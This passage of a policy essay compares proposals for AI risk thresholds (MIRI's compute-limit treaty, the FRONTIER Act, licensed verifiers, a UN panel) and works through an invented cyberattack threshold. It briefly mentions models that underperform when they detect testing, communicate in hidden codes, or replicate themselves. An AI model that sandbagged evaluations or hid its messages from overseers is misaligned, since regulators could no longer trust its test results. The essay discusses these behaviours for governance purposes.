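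A technical body would monitor these runs, test new models and propose new thresholds. Its director-general could change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. They would appoint the director-general and decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a conference would review the treaty every three years, and a country could leave with a year's notice.

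Compute gives the treaty a measurable endpoint if inspectors can find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. That figure assumes the chips run at full speed, so a real attempt would take longer. But the same chips could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which monitoring should begin, in 73 days, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size. The treaty would also have to regulate many organizations, since a well-funded university laboratory may own such a cluster.

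Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty. Even if they signed it, the need for consensus would make it fragile. If the two countries judged proposals independently and each approved 70% of them, only 49% would pass. Agreement would be even harder because the countries compete in the industry they would be limiting.

### How low to set a limit when nobody knows where the danger starts

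MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. It offers a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as a best guess, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake. It also allows for training methods becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP two years from now will achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, which is close to the EU's threshold.

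To make the argument about uncertainty more precise, suppose experts' best guess is that danger starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and that the harm from a misplaced threshold is proportional to how many powers of ten it is off by. If setting the threshold too high does *k* times as much harm as setting it too low by the same distance, the best threshold is the one with a 1 / (1 + *k*) chance that danger starts below it.

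| Cost of too high, relative to too low (*k*) | Chance that danger starts below the threshold | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 10 | 9% | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 100 | 1% | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

With these numbers, MIRI's threshold is best if *k* is about 43. Someone can therefore support a very low limit without believing that danger is near. If research cut the standard deviation to 0.5, the best threshold for the same *k* would rise a hundredfold, to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

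But research can't determine *k*, because it depends on how a society weighs a possible catastrophe against the medicines and economic growth that a low limit would delay. A commission that picks a threshold without instructions on how to weigh them makes that political choice itself.

### Interim limits, private verifiers and an agency definition

CFG wanted governments to begin with provisional limits, as radiologists and food scientists had. Its interim thresholds would have combined a compute limit with capabilities described in words, such as a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, replicate itself or rewrite its own code. Experts from government AI institutes, companies and universities would have turned the descriptions into numbers where they could. National regulators would have applied the thresholds, and a country could have accepted another's finding that a model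 was low-risk.

The weakest part of the plan was how thresholds would be revised. CFG left revision to the series of AI summits until a permanent body could take over, but the Paris summit, for which it wrote the brief, adopted no thresholds to revise. Radiologists had a standing commission that kept working between congresses. They also had a unit of dose from the start, whereas experts would have had to invent a measure for most of the capabilities on CFG's list.

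Some advocates of red lines want an independent body to define and check them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a discussion among 76 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Under one proposal made there, governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and licensed private organisations would work out the technical criteria and check models against them. A company that failed the check could lose its licence to operate. Reports of real incidents would show where the limits needed to change.

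This division resembles food law's division between risk management and risk assessment, but the Roundtable experts gave a verifier little to measure. They worried that any limit on AI systems improving themselves would be arbitrary, because the improvement is gradual. They listed AI-assisted cyberattacks among the unacceptable risks, but the red lines they discussed for that risk did not set a level of hacking ability. One would ban models that can communicate in hidden codes, and another would keep models away from sensitive data until they had passed a security audit.

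The Center for Data Innovation has a more modest plan. It wants Congress to tell the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to define frontier models by their relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to update the definition regularly. The definition would determine only which developers the law covers, so a mistake would give a developer too much or too little paperwork but wouldn't stop a model. People would still need to be able to trust the centre's measurements. Officials told it to pause its public reports in June 2026, so Congress would have to give it the task and also protect its right to publish.

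### Bills before the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private verifiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it in the House of Representatives, where it went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says it replaced a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that had drawn criticism for overriding state laws.

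Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as low enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk.

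That definition lets a private firm set *k*. One verifier could give great weight to faster medical research and approve a model that another would reject, and both would have followed the law. The developer also hires the firm that judges it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The bill's main protection is a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

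The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law. This makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but the government could also write standards and revise them often. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government update its standards in regular cycles, using verifiers' findings from one cycle to help write the next. Developers would choose their own verifiers, but the government would also assign audits. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and these reports could warn officials that models were approaching a limit.

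The FRONTIER Act would let the new official raise its compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but not lower it. This stops the regulator from extending its own reach, but the threshold will need to come down as better training methods produce equally capable models with less compute. Covering models that fall below it would take a new act of Congress.

The bill also gives the commerce secretary a stronger emergency power, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court, and Congress would receive a copy. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If the law had existed in June 2026, officials who wanted Anthropic's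 models off the market for this reason would have had to put their case in writing and defend it before a judge.

Other American proposals also focus on who may stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that three senators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the tests. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, with too little detail to score against the conditions.

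Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory tests at the Energy Department before a powerful model goes on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action and would require developers to be able to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI published a less strict blueprint in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the blueprint's evaluator could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead once the evaluation deadline had passed.

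These plans would let officials slow or halt AI development, but they don't specify how dangerous a model must be before officials do so. A commission could set a numerical threshold, but none of the published terms provides for such a commission.

### Experts who only advise, and companies that agree among themselves

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a design for an advisory body before the UN settled on its own. A committee of 15 to 20 scientists with no current ties to industry or government would write a yearly report, using the work of four specialist groups. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties, and one group could suggest thresholds for capabilities and risk.

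A council of 40 governments would approve the scientists and the report. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The United States and China could not delete an unwelcome finding by themselves, whereas they could veto a new threshold under MIRI's treaty. Any 14 governments could still block the report's approval. Morse and colleagues reject the consensus rule of the UN's climate panel because AI changes too fast for it, and would have the specialist groups publish every six months.

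The UN's panel can't propose thresholds, and the United States voted against appointing its members. Because the panel is purely advisory, no government has to respond to its reports. The reports could still help build the shared science of AI hazards that a later commission would need.

Industry consensus standards require even less of governments. Companies, customers and other interested groups draft a technical standard together and revise it until nobody strongly objects. A law can then refer to the standard. The White House favours industry-led standards, and the FRONTIER Act would have companies draw on widely accepted industry practice in their frameworks. The Future Society cites UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, as evidence that private certification can work on a large scale.

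Consensus works well for deciding how to run a test, because every developer benefits from results that others accept. It works less well for setting the score at which a developer must hold back its best product, because any company near that score has a reason to keep objecting. International standards also typically take about three years to develop. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that models can do would grow 512-fold in that time.

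### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

The House of Commons business committee said in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, that decisions on acceptable risk must rest with a government answerable to Parliament.

A commission can respect this principle if ministers state the acceptable risk and the experts work out which test result corresponds to it, much as the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet an inflation target. MIRI's treaty would not satisfy the principle because Britain would not have a seat on the original council, so Parliament could not choose or change the threshold. A British version of the FRONTIER Act would not satisfy it either, because a private verifier would weigh the benefits against the risk.

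The committee's principle makes a threshold more legitimate but doesn't make companies more likely to believe it will last. A government accountable to Parliament has to answer to members with data centres in their constituencies, who may want the threshold relaxed. To convince companies that a threshold will last, ministers would have to make it difficult to change, for example by requiring themselves to publish their reasons and win a vote first.

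The table scores each design on the conditions it would face if governments adopted it in December 2026.

| Design | Mature science | Measurable endpoint | Small regulated community | State buy-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's treaty | No, hence the low limit | Yes, compute | No | No |
| CFG's interim thresholds | No, expert consensus instead | Only for compute | Yes, for now | No, the Paris summit adopted none |
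| Athens Roundtable's licensed verifiers | No | Not yet | Yes, for now | Untested |
| Oxford's UN panel | Not needed for advice | Not needed for advice | Regulates nobody | Partial, with the US opposed to the UN's own panel |
| US agency definition | No | Depends on new tests | Yes, by design | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act | No | For coverage, but not for acceptable risk | Yes, through revenue and spending | Support in both parties, but not law |
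| Industry standards | No | Yes, if companies agree on tests | Yes, for now | Yes, while they cost little |

The designs with the most government support are those that require the least of governments. A designer can improve a proposal's scores for endpoints and community size by choosing what to measure and whom to cover, but can't create mature science or political will through a charter.

### One cyber threshold from threat model to revision

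This example uses invented numbers to show where each condition causes problems. Suppose a government asks a commission for a threshold that would catch AI models able to help criminals carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack.

The commission needs a threat model first. It could borrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, which is at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Two hundred ransom attacks that cost $5 million each would do $1 billion of damage but wouldn't meet the definition, because they are separate incidents. Lawyers would also have to decide whether lost business counts as property damage.

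The definition points to attacks that spread. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The commission's concern is that a criminal gang with an AI model could do something similar. The gang would have to break into a software supplier, reach the computers that produce its updates and insert malicious code without anyone noticing.

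The commission builds a simulated supplier and counts how often a model completes the whole attack within a fixed budget. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 15% would reach that threshold 46% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% would fall below it 24% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of each mistake falls to about 10%. The commission also has to specify which tools the model may use, so that different laboratories get similar results. It has to check, too, whether the model detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

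The commission has to derive the 20% from an accepted level of risk. Suppose ministers accept a 1% chance per year of such an attack. The commission expects 50 gangs to make one serious attempt each per year, and one in 100 successful break-ins to spread far enough to cost $1 billion. It then has to estimate how much harder a real supplier is to attack than the simulated one. The yearly risk is 50 × the test score × the share of that score that carries over to real targets × 1/100.

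| Share of the test score that carries over to real targets | Test score at which the yearly risk reaches 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 100% |

Immature hazard science causes the most trouble at this step. AISI could not establish whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, so nobody can say with confidence which row is right. If the commission picks the 10% row, which gives a threshold of 20%, and is wrong by a factor of five, the correct threshold is either 4% or 100%. The commission can still publish 20% as a provisional figure, as long as it also publishes the estimate behind it so that others can dispute it.

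The government must then ratify the threshold and attach a safeguard. For example, it could restrict a model above the threshold to defenders for its first 90 days, so that they can fix their software. Four or five leading developers could comply. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026, so the 90 days would probably end before anyone could download a similar model. A permanent ban would have to cover many more companies, including the Chinese ones that publish their weights.

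The first model to cross the threshold will test state buy-in. Its developer will ask for an exemption, arguing that rivals could catch up during the 90-day delay. Ministers will find it easier to refuse if they ratified the threshold before they knew whose model it would delay.

The commission should begin revising the threshold almost immediately, because the test will soon be too easy for new models. A harder simulation solves this, but the old threshold doesn't carry over to it, so the commission has to run several older models on both tests. If models that scored about 20% on the first test score about 6% on the second, a threshold of 20% on the first test becomes 6% on the second.

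Real attacks provide another reason to revise it. The commission would learn very little from a year without a catastrophe, because it expected only a 1% chance of one, but it would learn more from smaller break-ins. With a model that scores 20%, the estimates imply 50 × 20% × 10%, or one successful break-in at a supplier per year. If investigators found ten, the commission would know that it had badly underestimated either the number of attempts or how well the skill carries over. It could learn this before a break-in spread, but only if suppliers had to report attacks.

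### Ways to begin without all four conditions

A commission could start as an adviser and receive binding powers later. ICRP became influential through advice alone, and an AI commission could earn trust by publishing test results and forecasts that others can check. At first, it could report every credible position, as Morse and colleagues propose for their panel, instead of agreeing on one number. But governments can disregard advice for decades, as the EU did with JECFA's higher limit for acesulfame K, and an adviser without access to models can say little about them. Even an advisory commission needs at least a legal right to test models and a deadline for the government to answer its advice in writing.

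Automatic expiry is meant to keep a restriction from outlasting the evidence for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, holding back a model for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. These steps protect companies from a careless or vindictive official, but they also give companies five occasions to lobby. Expiry suits orders against a particular model but is riskier for a general threshold, because a government could abolish the threshold by letting it lapse. A law could instead require the commission to reconsider the threshold every six months and publish its reasons, with the old threshold staying in force until it does.

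Fast revision with later ratification helps when the science changes faster than legislatures can act. An emergency change under MIRI's draft treaty lapses unless both governments approve it, while a change to the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act goes ahead unless legislators object, so political deadlock would end the treaty change but let the EU one through. A commission could combine the treaty's quick start with the EU's default, so that a new threshold applies immediately and stands unless the legislature rejects it within three months. Governments might accept this if each change were small. A rule against more than doubling or halving a threshold in one revision would limit the damage from a mistake while letting the commission keep up with steady progress.

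A commission could start with one hazard and learn from the one that can be measured best, which for now is cyberattacks. Politicians may prefer to start with the hazard they fear most. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators drafting the Senate bill, said it concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to Stan. For those hazards, a commission could set requirements for safeguards instead of capabilities, as the recombinant DNA committee did with airlocks and weakened bacteria. For example, it might require that skilled testers fail to get forbidden biological advice from a model in 1,000 hours of trying. An inspector could check that without knowing how many attacks the advice would cause. However, the rule would not address models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

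### Would waiting for the conditions leave AI without limits in time?

Someone who fears rapid progress could object that insisting on the conditions would cause delay. The AI Futures Project predicts that AI will overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, and a new commission might not have finished its first rules by then. CFG argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty.

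This is a good argument against waiting for mature science. Limits on radiation and recombinant DNA both came before the science was mature, and experts revised them as they learned more. It's also a good argument against waiting for the regulated community to shrink, since falling costs will make it larger. But a threshold without a repeatable test leads to disputes about whether anyone has crossed it, as has already happened with the wording of the proposed red lines, and a threshold without government support is only advice. Waiting won't produce either the tests or the support, so someone has to build the tests, and a government has to pass a law while the cost of complying is still low.

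Even without a provisional number from a commission, AI would have some limits in the meantime, including the developers' own and the secret cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409. The commission's number therefore only has to improve on limits that companies can loosen themselves or that outsiders can't see. For cyberattacks, a published test with 100 attempts and a temporary safeguard would probably be an improvement.

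MIRI would answer that people can learn this way only if they survive their mistakes, and that a 90-day delay does nothing to stop a superintelligence. Provisional limits do depend on being able to correct them. If the first serious error could leave no chance for correction, a very low limit makes more sense, but it also has the least government support and the largest regulated community. Whether the danger justifies such a limit despite these drawbacks depends on *k*. A commission can supply evidence about *k* but has no special authority on it.

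Governments could prepare for such a limit without first agreeing that they need it. In MIRI's gradual path, the United States and China would begin by tracking AI chips within their own borders and setting up secure channels between senior officials. Later, they would notify each other of major training runs and jointly test ways to verify limits. These records of chips and training runs would also help a commission whose work never extended beyond cyberattacks.
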